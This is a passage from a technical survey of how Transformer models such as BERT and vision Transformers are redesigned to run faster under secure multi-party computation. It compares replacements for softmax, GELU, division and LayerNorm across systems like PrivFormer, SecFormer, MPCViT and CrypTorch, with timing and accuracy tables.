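The paper names two limitations. All the measurements come from one MPC system, CrypTen, and the speed-ups would differ in a system with faster comparisons or exponentials. The student is also as large as its teacher, so the matrix products take as long as before, and they make up most of the running time once softmax and GELU are replaced. A smaller student would reduce that time. Jiao and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a four-layer student with about an eighth of BERT-base's parameters could keep 96.8% of its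 GLUE score, but that student used the ordinary softmax and learned from a large text corpus. Li and colleagues left combining a smaller network with faster functions to future work.

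## How does PrivFormer avoid softmax over every pair of tokens?

MPCFormer's 2Quad makes each attention weight easier to compute, but the servers still compute one weight for every pair of tokens. PrivFormer (Akimoto, Fukuchi and colleagues, EuroS&P 2023) changes the order of the multiplications in attention so that the servers never compute these weights, at least in the encoder. It applies this idea to the original 2017 Transformer, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output one token at a time.

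### Three servers and no dealer

PrivFormer hands the computation to separate servers, as *SecFormer* does, but all three of its servers help run the model. The design assumes an honest majority, meaning at most one of the three is corrupt. This assumption removes the need for a trusted dealer, but two servers that pooled their data could read everything.

PrivFormer's underlying software is Falcon, which Wagh, Tople and colleagues built for image-recognition networks in *FALCON* (2020). Falcon splits a number x into three shares, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and gives each server two of them. Server 1 holds x₁ and x₂, server 2 holds x₂ and x₃, and server 3 holds x₃ and x₁. If y is split the same way, this overlap makes it easy to compute xy, because for each of the product's nine terms xᵢyⱼ, some server holds both factors. Server 1 computes x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁, the others compute the remaining six terms,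 and the three results add up to xy. Each server then masks its result with a random number and sends it to a neighbour, so that every server again holds two shares.

The overlap also helps the servers detect cheating. When they reveal a number, each receives its missing share from both of the others and stops if the two copies differ. Falcon uses this kind of redundancy to protect against a malicious server, though that server can still make the computation abort.

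Signs are harder to compute because the sign of a hidden number depends on the top bits of its three shares and on the carry from the lower bits. To find the carry, the servers add a random number to the hidden one, reveal the sum and compare that sum with the random number, whose bits they already hold in shares. The comparison ends with the servers multiplying 32 factors, one for each bit, in pairs over several stages. A ReLU needs all these steps, plus a multiplication that keeps the number or sets it to zero.

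Akimoto and colleagues measured these costs for Falcon's operations and for the functions they built from them:

| Operation | Time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.17 ms | 4 |
| ReLU | 6.21 ms | 30 |
| Exponential | 9.78 ms | 32 |
| Inverse (1/x) | 43.84 ms | 215 |
| Inverse square root | 57.47 ms | 260 |

These operations take several times more rounds than in CrypTen, where an exponential takes 8 rounds and a division takes 36. Multiplication takes four rounds instead of one, probably because Falcon uses an exact but slow protocol to remove the surplus fractional digits. The inverse is slow because Falcon first finds the largest power of two not exceeding the divisor, which takes a series of comparisons. The servers learn this power of two but nothing else about the divisor.

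Replacing each exponential with a ReLU would save little, because a ReLU takes almost as many rounds and exchanges the same amount of data. To be faster, a redesign on Falcon has to use fewer nonlinear functions or remove the inverse, and PrivFormer's attention does both on long inputs.

### From softmax attention to ReLU attention

For a token with query qᵢ, softmax attention computes

outputᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d),

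where kⱼ and vⱼ are the keys and values of all the tokens and d is the length of a query. The exponential contains both a query and a key, so an input of S tokens needs S² exponentials.

Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, removed this dependence to make ordinary Transformers faster on long inputs. Their network, the Performer, replaces the exponential with a dot product φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ), where the function φ turns a query or a key into a list of r numbers called features. The top half of the formula then becomes

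Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀ (Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼᵀ).

The bracket on the right is an r × d matrix that doesn't depend on i, so the network computes it once and uses it for every query. If Q′ and K′ are the matrices of features, the network computes Q′(K′ᵀV) instead of (Q′K′ᵀ)V. This gives the same result without computing the S × S matrix Q′K′ᵀ.

Suppose three tokens have keys with features (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) and values 10, 20 and 30, and one query has features (1, 2). Computing the weights first gives 3, 3 and 4, so the weighted sum of the values is 30 + 60 + 120 = 210. Multiplying each key by its value first and adding the results gives the table (30, 0) + (20, 20) + (0, 60) = (50, 80), and the query's dot product with it is also 50 + 160 = 210. The weights add up to 10, so the Performer divides by 10 and outputs 21.

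The features can be chosen to imitate softmax. If ω is a random vector with normally distributed entries, the average of exp(ω·x − |x|²/2) · exp(ω·y − |y|²/2) is exactly exp(x·y), so a few hundred random vectors give a good estimate. This version still needs an exponential for every feature. Choromanski and colleagues also tried other functions, including ReLU, and PrivFormer uses the ReLU version:

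ReLUAttention(Q, K, V) = c · Q′(K′ᵀV), with Q′ = ReLU(QΩ) and K′ = ReLU(KΩ).

Ω is a random matrix with d rows and r columns, and c is a constant. The servers multiply the queries and keys by Ω and apply ReLU. They then multiply K′ᵀ by V, and multiply Q′ by that product. Based on the rounds measured for each operation, this takes about 4 + 30 + 4 + 4 = 42 rounds. Softmax attention takes about 259, of which 215 are for the inverse. Neither total depends on input length.

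ReLU attention does not approximate softmax, however many features it uses. As r grows, the weight between a query and a key approaches a fixed multiple of |q||k|(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. A key that points in the same direction as the query gets π (about 3.1) times the weight of an equally long key at right angles to it. With softmax, this ratio is e⁸, or nearly 3,000, when d = 64 and the queries and keys have length 8. A network with ReLU attention therefore has to learn to work with much more even weights.

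### Where the accuracy claim comes from

Akimoto and colleagues measured time and communication but not accuracy on any task. They rely on the Performer paper for the claim that ReLU attention predicts about as well as softmax when r is large enough.

The evidence for that claim is good but comes from different conditions. Choromanski and colleagues trained 36-layer networks to predict missing or following parts of protein sequences, and the ReLU version was more accurate than the ordinary Transformer in both tasks. On a benchmark of small images, it matched their softmax approximation. These networks used ReLU attention from the start of training. When Choromanski and colleagues moved a trained Transformer's weights into a Performer, they used the softmax approximation. Even then, accuracy was only 0.07 at first and needed a short period of further training to recover. Anyone converting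 an existing model to ReLU attention should expect to need considerably more training.

PrivFormer also leaves out the Performer's division. In the example above, it would output 210c instead of 21, which is correct only if c is 1/10. The total of the weights differs between queries and tends to grow with the number of tokens, while c stays the same. Training may compensate, since LayerNorm rescales the vectors after attention. But the Performer's accuracy results are not direct evidence for the version PrivFormer runs, because the Performer's default settings for ReLU attention include the division.

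PrivFormer sets r, the number of features, to 266 for query vectors of length d = 64, which matches 64 × ln 64. Choromanski and colleagues proved that on the order of d log d features are enough to approximate softmax attention accurately, whatever the length of the input. But their theorem is about features that approximate softmax, so it gives no particular reason to use 266 with ReLU either.

### Counting exponentials and ReLUs

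Each attention head needs S² exponentials with softmax, or 2rS ReLUs with ReLU attention, because each token's query and key have r features each. With r = 266, the counts are as follows.

| Tokens | Exponentials (S²) | ReLUs (2rS) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 34,048 |
| 532 | 283,024 | 283,024 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 544,768 |

ReLU attention needs eight times as many nonlinear evaluations at 64 tokens, breaks even at 532 and needs about half as many at 1,024.

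The measured advantage is much larger. Akimoto and colleagues timed both kinds of attention on Amazon's cloud for 32 to 1,024 tokens. The LAN tests used three servers in one region, with a bandwidth of 4.93 gigabits per second and a ping of 1.17 milliseconds. The WAN tests used servers in Ohio, Tokyo and London, with a bandwidth of 97.4 megabits per second and a ping of 141.67 milliseconds. The time for softmax attention grew with the square of the number of tokens, while the time for ReLU attention grew linearly. At 1,024 tokens, ReLU attention was 9.41 times faster on the LAN and 8.25 times faster on the WAN, and it exchanged one twelfth of the data.

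The count leaves out several things that favour ReLU attention. A ReLU takes about two thirds as long as an exponential, which raises the expected speed-up at 1,024 tokens from about twofold to about threefold. Softmax also has to multiply every exponential by the inverse of its row's total. ReLU attention also needs about 217 fewer rounds per layer. On the WAN, that saves between 15 and 31 seconds per layer at any input length, depending on whether a round takes half the ping time or all of it. This saving could make ReLU attention faster even on short inputs, where it needs more nonlinear evaluations than softmax.

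None of this explains the twelvefold reduction in data. An exponential and a ReLU exchange the same amount of data, so halving their number should roughly halve the communication, and the extra multiplications in softmax add little. The figures for single operations may not hold for batches of a million numbers. The softmax formula that Akimoto and colleagues use doesn't subtract the maximum, so the baseline doesn't include the work of finding it. A softmax like CrypTen's, which does include that step, would have been even slower.

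*MLFormer* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more modest estimate for a similar design. It puts linear attention into CrypTen, using a fixed function instead of random features and keeping the division. Its tests ran a one-layer image Transformer on a single machine, so they are weak evidence about slow networks. With 100 tokens, linear attention alone barely reduced the time, from 0.424 to 0.414 seconds. With 1,024 tokens, it reduced the time from 1.386 to 0.503 seconds, a 2.8-fold speed-up. Linformer, which shortens the list of tokens but keeps softmax, took 0.506 seconds.

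Their fastest version is 4.7 times faster than softmax at 1,024 tokens, but part of the gain comes from weaker privacy. To compute the exponential of a hidden number x, it subtracts a random mask between −4 and 4 and reveals the difference to all the servers. The servers then know x to within 4, although x can be anywhere between about −10 and 30. CrypTen's masks cover the whole 64-bit range.

Liu and colleagues tested accuracy on small pictures of clothing. A two-layer network with linear attention and the new protocols scored 83.67%, and an ordinary Transformer scored 83.66%. Both models learned the task from scratch, and classifying these pictures is much easier than the language tasks on which MPCFormer lost accuracy.

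### Why causal masking breaks the shortcut

In the encoder, each token can attend to the whole input. In the decoder, causal masking restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. Softmax attention can apply this mask easily by removing the unwanted entries from the S × S matrix, which holds a weight for every pair of tokens. ReLU attention doesn't form this matrix. It computes K′ᵀV, which sums over all the tokens, so there are no individual weights to remove.

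In the three-token example, only the third token may use the full table, (50, 80). The second has to use (50, 20), which leaves out the third token's contribution, and the first has to use (30, 0), so every token needs its own table.

Akimoto and colleagues compare two solutions. The naive one processes the tokens one at a time, so computation still grows with rS, but the number of rounds grows with S. If each token needed only one four-round multiplication, 1,024 tokens would take 4,096 rounds, or five to ten minutes for one layer on their WAN.

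The alternative, which they call "QK first", keeps the number of rounds constant by going back to the original order of multiplication:

1. Compute the features Q′ and K′ with the random matrix and ReLU, as before.
2. Multiply Q′ by K′ᵀ to get a weight for every pair of tokens.
3. Set the weights for later tokens to zero. Their positions are public, so each server can do this to its own shares without sending any messages.
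4. Multiply the result by V and by the constant c.

This avoids the exponential and the inverse, but computation and communication again grow with S². PrivFormer's main advantage on long inputs therefore applies to the encoder, not to masked attention in the decoder.

A third solution avoids both problems, but its tables are large. The servers compute the products of keys and values for all tokens at once, then form all the running totals without further messages. Choromanski and colleagues describe this method for the ordinary Performer, and Liu and colleagues wrote GPU code for it under MPC, which cut the time for an image-generation task from 15.9 to 6.3 seconds. With PrivFormer's settings, each token's table has 266 × 64 = 17,024 entries, and the servers have to exchange messages about all of them. Computing QK first needs only S weights per token, so it sends less data for any input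 shorter than about 17,000 tokens.

### Running the whole Transformer

The full model in the experiments has six encoder and six decoder layers, vectors of length 512 and eight heads. PrivFormer runs the encoder once and the decoder once for each of the S output tokens. With 64 tokens, inference takes 19 minutes on the LAN, or about 18 seconds per token, and 7.23 hours on the WAN, or nearly seven minutes per token.

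These times exclude the embedding and the final output layer, which PrivFormer treats as local computation outside the protocol. This avoids the slow private lookups that Wang and colleagues measured, but presumably requires the user to have those parts of the model. The test also gives little evidence of how much ReLU attention helps on long inputs, because 64 tokens is far below the break-even point of 532.

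Although Falcon can protect against a malicious server, Akimoto and colleagues ran their tests with semi-honest ones. Cheng and colleagues later examined PrivFormer with malicious security and found that Falcon's comparison protocol took about half of the running time on a LAN and more than 80% on a WAN. Comparisons take so much of the time because PrivFormer replaces the exponentials and inverses in attention with ReLUs, which require comparisons, and the feed-forward layers of the original Transformer already use ReLU.

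Faster comparisons therefore help a great deal. The comparison protocol in Cheng and colleagues' own system, Mosformer, takes 18 rounds. Falcon's takes about 1.6 times as many and sends 3.9 times as much data. Mosformer runs a Transformer block 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than PrivFormer and Falcon, even though it keeps the ordinary softmax. Cheng and colleagues also point out that PrivFormer supports only the original Transformer, not BERT or GPT, which use GELU.

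### Random features for private tuning

More recent work uses random features to adapt a model to private data. For example, a hospital has training examples it can't share, and a company has a model it won't release. Training under MPC is even slower than inference because the servers also have to compute how each weight should change.

*SecP-Tuning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that computation by using only ordinary runs of the model. It leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts a prompt of 50 artificial tokens placed before the text. The servers run the model under MPC and return the output to the data owner, who measures the error and changes the prompt without cryptography, then tries again. Attention then becomes the main remaining bottleneck, and SecP-Tuning replaces softmax with random-feature attention.

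Unlike PrivFormer, it uses features that approximate softmax. They are cosines of random projections, and the formula keeps the division. Cosines are normally slow under MPC, but they have a convenient property. A dealer supplies shares of a random number t and of sin t and cos t. The two servers reveal δ = x + t, reduced to a single period of the cosine so that it discloses nothing about x, and then use

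cos x = cos δ cos t + sin δ sin t.

Both servers know δ, so each can multiply its shares of cos t and sin t by public numbers. The cosine takes one round, compared with 30 for a ReLU in PrivFormer. Without this trick, random-feature attention was slower than softmax at 64 and 128 tokens. That fits the count of nonlinear functions, since with SecP-Tuning's 128 features, random-feature attention would evaluate more of them than softmax on inputs shorter than 256 tokens.

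The main test used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, with 512 tokens of input.

| Method | LAN time per step | Data exchanged | WAN time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 652 s | 971 GB | 5,495 s |
| Prompt tuning with gradients | 882 s | 1,116 GB | 7,287 s |
| SecP-Tuning with softmax | 174 s | 205 GB | 834 s |
| SecP-Tuning with random features | 55 s | 57 GB | 211 s |

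(The LAN has a bandwidth of 3 gigabits per second and a delay of 0.8 milliseconds, and the WAN has 100 megabits per second and 80 milliseconds.)

SecP-Tuning is about 12 times faster than full fine-tuning on the LAN. Random-feature attention accounts for a factor of 3.2, and the rest comes from running only forward passes. On the WAN, random-feature attention speeds it up by a factor of 3.9. *SECFWT* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported about 10.2 times less computation time and 14.8 times less communication, with a performance loss of under 3%.

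The accuracy results are mixed. With 16 training examples per class, replacing softmax with random features raises the average over five language tasks from 75.3 to 76.6. The whole gain comes from MRPC, where the score rises by almost 14 points. Accuracy on Yelp reviews falls from 91.5% to 85.2%, and the other three tasks change by less than two points. On RTE, both versions score about 53%, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer.

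Unlike PrivFormer's ReLU features, cosine features can also be negative, so the total by which attention divides can come close to zero or change sign. Choromanski and colleagues found that such features made training highly unstable on a large collection of books. SecP-Tuning removes one source of instability by not training the network's weights, but the model still performs this division every time it runs.

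## Which functions and layers can be replaced with the least loss?

MPCFormer replaces softmax and GELU throughout the network. If most of the accuracy loss comes from one of the two functions, or from a few layers, a model owner could keep the originals there and still get most of the speedup. Researchers have tested this by function, by attention head and, most recently, with a compiler that makes the choice separately for each operation.

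### Keeping GELU and replacing only softmax

*SecFormer* replaces softmax with MPCFormer's 2Quad but computes GELU accurately with a faster protocol. The owner then distils the modified network from the original, using MPCFormer's training settings. The table gives scores on five GLUE tasks.

| Task | BERT-base: original | Quad + 2Quad | GELU + 2Quad | BERT-large: original | Quad + 2Quad | GELU + 2Quad |
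|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 91.7 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 92.0 |
| CoLA | 57.8 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 0 | 61.3 |
| STS-B | 89.1 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 90.2 | 52.1 | 89.2 |
| MRPC | 90.3 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 81.4 | 88.7 |
| RTE | 69.7 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 75.5 | 59.2 | 72.6 |
| Average | 79.7 | 75.4 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 56.1 | 80.8 |
| Average without distillation | – | 48.0 | 75.9 | – | 36.7 | 79.6 |

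Keeping GELU reduces the average loss from 4.3 points to 0.9 in BERT-base and from 26 points to 1.3 in BERT-large. It also makes distillation much less important. Distillation adds 27 points to BERT-base with Quad and 2Quad, but only 2.9 with GELU and 2Quad. It adds 1.2 points to BERT-large with GELU and 2Quad, so ordinary fine-tuning would be nearly sufficient for an owner who keeps GELU.

On QNLI, CoLA and RTE, *SecFormer*'s BERT-base averages 69.8 without distillation and 72.4 with it. Li and colleagues tested the same functions and got 69.7 and 71.0. The scores without distillation nearly match, but the 1.4-point gap between the distilled scores suggests that a difference of about a point between two systems may come from training rather than design.

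In Li and colleagues' own test, BERT-large lost only 0.7 points on average, but it used 2ReLU, and the average left out CoLA and STS-B, the two tasks with the largest losses in the *SecFormer* test. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the whole difference, because both tests include QNLI and RTE, which fell by 4.6 and 16.3 points in the *SecFormer* test.

*SecFormer* attributes its advantage mainly to the accurate GELU. The two sets of results together support a narrower conclusion, that BERT-large collapses because Quad is combined with 2Quad. BERT-large tolerates Quad when 2ReLU replaces softmax, and it tolerates 2Quad when GELU is kept. BERT-base shows a milder form of the same effect. One plausible reason is that 2Quad's weights still sum to one, which keeps attention's output within the range of the values it averages, while Quad's output grows with the square of its input. Quad could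 therefore magnify the errors that 2Quad introduces, and BERT-large has 24 layers in which this can happen.

### GELU from seven sine waves

GELU is x/2 · (1 + erf(x/√2)), and erf is the only difficult part. It is close to −1 for inputs below −1.7 and close to 1 for inputs above 1.7. Between those points *SecFormer* approximates it by a Fourier series, a weighted sum of sine waves:

f(z) = 1.258 sin(πz/10) − 0.030 sin(2πz/10) + 0.382 sin(3πz/10) − 0.052 sin(4πz/10) + 0.196 sin(5πz/10) − 0.062 sin(6πz/10) + 0.118 sin(7πz/10).

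The servers compute GELU as follows:

1. Each server divides its share of x by √2 to get a share of z. This takes no messages.
2. Two comparisons test whether z is below −1.7 and whether it is below 1.7. The results give three hidden bits, which mark z as low, middle or high.
3. The servers compute the seven sines in one round, with the same masking trick that SecP-Tuning uses for cosines.
4. They multiply f(z) by the middle bit, add the high bit and subtract the low bit, which gives erf(z).
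5. They add 1 and multiply by x/2.

For x = 1, the sines add up to 0.693, while the true value of erf is 0.683. The resulting GELU is 0.847 instead of 0.841. The error is largest at the cut-off, where erf is really 0.984 and the protocol rounds it up to 1. That makes GELU too large by about 0.019, which matches the maximum error that Kei and Chow give for this method. (The published pseudocode applies the cut-off to x instead of z, which would make the error about four times as large.)

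*SecFormer* reports that the servers exchange 7,210 bits to compute one GELU, including 6,912 for the two comparisons. The sines need only 42 bits because the waves repeat every 20 units, so the servers can send the remainder after division by 20 instead of a full 64-bit number. More efficient sines would therefore barely reduce communication. Computing Quad requires only 128 bits.

### Division and square roots by repeated multiplication

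2Quad still divides by a sum of squares, and CrypTen's division takes 36 rounds. *SecFormer* replaces that division with a method Robert Goldschmidt described in 1964, which repeatedly multiplies the numerator and denominator of a fraction by the same number until the denominator approaches 1. At each step, that number is 2 − q, where q is the current denominator and starts between 0 and 2. For example, 0.3/0.5 becomes 0.45/0.75, then 0.5625/0.9375, then 0.598/0.996, and the numerator approaches the answer, 0.6. The distance between q and 1 squares at every step, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.0625 to 0.004.

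Both multiplications in a step of Goldschmidt's method can share a round, whereas a step of Newton's method takes two rounds. Goldschmidt's method also needs no starting guess, which CrypTen computes using an exponential. However, q has to start in the right range. *SecFormer* divides the sum of squares by a public constant, 5,000, to bring it between 0.001 and 1.999, and then runs 13 steps in 13 rounds. At the lower end of that range, the error would be 1.7% after 12 steps but falls to 0.03% after 13.

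A fixed scaling constant may not suit every input. If 2Quad uses MPCFormer's c = 5 and all 128 scores are 0, the sum of squares is 3,200, which a scaling constant of 5,000 reduces to 0.64. With 512 such scores, the sum is 12,800, which scales to 2.56, and the calculation diverges. An owner should therefore check the scaling constant against the sums that the retrained network produces.

LayerNorm needs 1/√q, where q is a variance scaled down in the same way, this time by 2,000. The servers start with p = 1 and repeat three operations:

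- m = (3 − q)/2
- p becomes p·m
- q becomes q·m²

Each step multiplies p by a factor and q by the square of that factor, so as q approaches 1, p approaches the inverse square root of q's starting value. If q starts at 0.25, the first four steps bring p to 1.375, 1.738, 1.951 and 1.998, approaching 2. Eleven steps take 22 rounds. According to *SecFormer*, CrypTen's LayerNorm computes a square root and then a division, which together take 54 rounds, going by the figures for those two operations.

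### What remains once softmax and GELU are cheap

*SecFormer* gives running times for four versions of BERT-base with 512 tokens, all run on CrypTen. One is a reimplementation of PUMA, which keeps the original functions and improves only the protocols.

| Seconds | CrypTen | PUMA | MPCFormer | SecFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU or Quad | 16.5 | 16.3 | 0.4 | 8.1 |
| Softmax or 2Quad | 37.3 | 42.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
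| LayerNorm | 6.6 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Total | 71.1 | 69.7 | 18.6 | 19.5 |

Accurate GELU adds 7.8 seconds to inference in SecFormer, but SecFormer is only 5% slower than MPCFormer because its faster division and LayerNorm recover most of that time. Those two protocols would speed up MPCFormer just as well. A network with Quad, 2Quad and SecFormer's other protocols should take about 11.7 seconds. Compared with that network, keeping GELU makes inference take about two thirds longer, but raises accuracy by 3.4 points in BERT-base and almost 25 in BERT-large.

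Replacing softmax is a much better tradeoff at this input length. Switching from PUMA's softmax to SecFormer's 2Quad saves about 41 seconds, five times as much as replacing GELU would, and lowers the score by about a point.

"Everything else" is mostly matrix products, and it takes 44% of SecFormer's time. Even if every other function took no time, the run would still take 8.5 seconds, so changing functions alone could make CrypTen's 71.1-second run at most about eight times faster. For this reason, *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* argues that designers should optimise all the layers together. On a slow network, LayerNorm may become the next bottleneck. It accounts for 43 to 45% of all rounds in Kei and Chow's system, where the number of rounds for softmax doesn't grow with input length.

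Kei and Chow also found a security problem behind the SecFormer timings. It lies in truncation, which removes the surplus factor of 2^16 after each multiplication. CrypTen has a truncation protocol for two parties that needs no messages, and another for three or more that takes a round and uses random numbers prepared in advance. SecFormer's results rely on the second protocol, which cryptographers showed in 2023 to be insecure because it misuses those random numbers. The two-party protocol is still considered secure and saves a round, so a corrected run might be faster, but the split of running time between functions could change. The flaw concerns secrecy, so it doesn't affect the accuracy results.

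### Choosing head by head in a vision Transformer

Softmax may also matter more in some places than in others. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *MPCViT* (2023), tested this on vision Transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. They first trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with ten kinds of attention and timed each under MPC on a simulated WAN. The main results were:

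| Attention | Accuracy | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.69% | 6.82 s |
| 2ReLU | 92.31% | 5.32 s |
| 2Quad | 91.86% | 4.22 s |
| Scaling (scores divided by the number of tokens) | 91.52% | 0.66 s |
| Squared scores, no division | 91.27% | 0.72 s |
| Linformer | 90.85% | 5.44 s |
| ReLU capped at 6, no division | 90.50% | 3.02 s |

Scaling attention, which has no nonlinear function, is 1.2 points less accurate than softmax but runs ten times faster. The two replacements that normalise the weights, 2ReLU and 2Quad, are the most accurate, but the division makes them much slower than scaling. ReLU without a cap or a division failed to train. PrivFormer might have the same problem because it also omits the division, although it applies ReLU to features of the queries and keys rather than to the scores.

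Zeng and colleagues then let the network mix 2ReLU, the most accurate replacement, with scaling, the fastest. Every attention head gets a number α between 0 and 1 and computes

α · (2ReLU attention) + (1 − α) · (scaling attention).

All the α's start at 1 and are trained together with the network's weights. The objective is the usual classification loss plus λ times a latency penalty, which multiplies each head's α by the measured latency of its attention and sums over all heads. A head therefore keeps a high α only if 2ReLU improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. If all layers have the same size, every head should have roughly the same latency, so the same α adds about the same penalty in any head.

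After the search, the owner chooses what fraction of heads keep 2ReLU, such as 10% or 50%. The heads with the largest α's keep it, and the others use only scaling. One search can therefore produce several networks with different trade-offs between speed and accuracy. The owner then trains the chosen network from scratch, with the ordinary softmax network of the same size as its teacher. The loss combines the correct labels, the teacher's predictions and the teacher's last-layer features.

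On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, the network with 2ReLU in 10% of its heads was 1.9 points more accurate than the softmax network and 6.2 times faster. With 2ReLU in 30% of its heads, it was 1.3 points more accurate than MPCFormer's redesign and 2.9 times faster. The accuracy gain probably comes from distillation, which raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.0% when 70% of heads kept 2ReLU. The softmax baseline was apparently trained without distillation, so the speed-up is a more reliable result than the accuracy gain.

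Choosing by head was only slightly better than choosing by layer. With half of the attention keeping 2ReLU, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.21% for heads, 93.16% for individual rows of the attention matrix and 93.01% for whole layers. Differences this small could easily be chance variation between training runs. The choice of layers was more consistent. In the nine-layer network, the middle layers tended to keep 2ReLU, while the early and final ones switched to scaling. The α's followed similar patterns when Zeng and colleagues changed λ, the number of heads or the dataset.

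### Removing GELU and other searches

Once attention is efficient, GELU becomes the main source of overhead in the small CIFAR networks. An extended version, MPCViT+, gives each token position in each layer a second number, β, and computes β · GELU(x) + (1 − β) · x. It removes GELU where β falls below a threshold. With nothing left between the matrix that widens the vector and the one that narrows it, the owner can multiply them in advance to get a single smaller matrix. This removes some of the matrix multiplication that SecFormer leaves in place. Zeng and colleagues add a ReLU after the merged matrix, which adds less overhead than GELU because it acts on the shorter vector.

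With 2ReLU in 30% of heads, MPCViT+ reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 43.9 seconds. Leaving out the extra ReLU reduced the time by 2.5 seconds and accuracy by 0.2 points. Zeng and colleagues still found that removing GELU lowered accuracy somewhat, and concluded that GELU is important in vision Transformers.

Three other projects from 2023 differ mainly in what they allow training to change. *SAL-ViT* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) combines a search over attention modules with a learnable form of 2Quad, so training can adjust the formula that MPCFormer fixed by hand. *RNA-ViT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) redesigns the attention module, reducing its dimensions and approximating the normalisation. *PriViT* (Dhyani, Mo and colleagues) uses a gradient-based search to decide where simple polynomial approximations can replace GELU and where squared attention can replace softmax.

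### Tuning a finished model automatically

All these searches require training. *CrypTorch* (Liu, Tan and Maeng, 2025) presents a compiler that instead tunes the accuracy of each approximation in an already trained model, leaving the weights unchanged. CrypTen, for instance, approximates the exponential as (1 + x/2^t)^(2^t) with t = 8, and a lower t is faster but less accurate. With t = 1 the formula is (1 + x/2)², which after normalisation is 2Quad with c = 2. With t = 0 and negative results set to zero, it is ReLU(1 + x), which is similar to 2ReLU. MPCFormer's replacements are thus extreme settings of an approximation that CrypTen already uses.

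Unlike MPCFormer, CrypTorch still subtracts the maximum score before taking the exponential, so lowering t doesn't remove the search for the maximum.

The default setting isn't always accurate enough either. The approximation diverges for inputs below about −512. Liu, Tan and Maeng found that BERT produces such inputs, and that they ruined its output under the default settings of both CrypTen and SecretFlow, another MPC framework. Setting the exponential to zero for very negative inputs fixes this but needs a comparison, so the compiler has a second setting for each exponential that turns this cut-off on or off. For GELU, the compiler can choose a fourth-degree polynomial, a quadratic or ReLU.

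The owner supplies held-out data and a limit on how much the output may deteriorate. The compiler then repeats the following steps:

1. Make one or more approximations cruder.
2. Run the model with these approximations on an ordinary GPU, without cryptography.
3. Measure the change in the model's loss, which responds to smaller differences than accuracy does.
4. Keep the change if the loss stays within the limit, and otherwise undo it and try another.

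The search is practical because the compiler tests combinations without cryptography. It tried 441 to 468 combinations for BERT-base in about four and a half hours, and 382 to 417 for the image model ViT-B/16 in about ten hours.

Liu, Tan and Maeng compared the results with CrypTen++, their own optimised version of CrypTen. The ranges cover BERT-base, ViT-B/16 and EfficientNetV2-S, an image network that isn't a Transformer.

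| Accuracy loss allowed | Speed-up on LAN | Speed-up on WAN |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 1.20–1.38 | 1.19–1.42 |
| Under 2% | 1.21–1.55 | 1.24–1.62 |
| Under 5% | 1.31–1.70 | 1.35–1.80 |

These speed-ups are much smaller than MPCFormer's, partly because the baseline is much faster and partly because the weights can't adapt. The headline figure of up to 8.6 times faster than CrypTen includes gains from both tuning and general software improvements. The main tests also treated the model's weights as public. With secret weights, the largest speed-up on the WAN fell from 1.80 times to 1.69 times.

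CrypTen++ also changes which function is most worth replacing. When it runs BERT-base and ViT-B/16, GELU takes 34.5 to 44.5% of the running time and the exponential in softmax takes 26.5 to 31.4%. In the SecFormer measurements, softmax took more than twice as long as GELU, but those measurements used older software and 512 tokens, compared with 128 for BERT in CrypTen++. For short inputs on optimised software, GELU may now take longer than softmax, even though replacing GELU harms BERT most.

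### Where images and language differ

With a 2% limit and no retraining, the compiler used the crudest exponential, t = 0, in 36 of 49 places in ViT-B/16, but three places needed the full t = 8. Some of these exponentials are in softmax, and others supply starting guesses for LayerNorm's square root. The effect of simplifying a softmax depended heavily on its position. Using t = 0 with the cut-off lowered accuracy by 0.68% in the second softmax and by 4.2% in the fourth. The compiler couldn't simplify any of the GELUs.

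BERT-base, fine-tuned for the film-review task SST-2, tolerated more simplification. Almost all of its exponentials dropped to t = 0 with the cut-off, and some GELUs became simpler, the first of them a plain ReLU. But SST-2 is an easy task, and MPCFormer lost only about a point on it. CoLA and STS-B would be a harder test of the same settings.

BERT also worked with very crude exponentials in the LayerNorms before GELU. The exponential there only provides a first guess, which Newton's method then improves, so this doesn't mean that LayerNorm itself is unnecessary.

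The image results for GELU seem to conflict. ViT-B/16 needed an accurate GELU, yet MPCViT+ removed it from some tokens with little loss of accuracy. Retraining most likely explains the difference, because the MPCViT+ networks learned all their weights after the change. Retraining matters for attention too. A small image network can learn CIFAR-10 from scratch without softmax and lose only 1.2 points, but a BERT model relies on pretraining that a few thousand task examples can't replace. Zeng and colleagues expect their search to work for BERT and GPT, but they tested it only on images.

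The studies also disagree about which layers matter. MPCViT's search removed 2ReLU from the final layers, while in ViT-B/16 the later softmaxes generally needed more accurate exponentials than the earlier ones. The networks differ in size, training data and whether they could adapt to the changes, so neither pattern is a safe rule for another model, and its owner would have to repeat the search.

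## Do the redesigns work for models that generate text?

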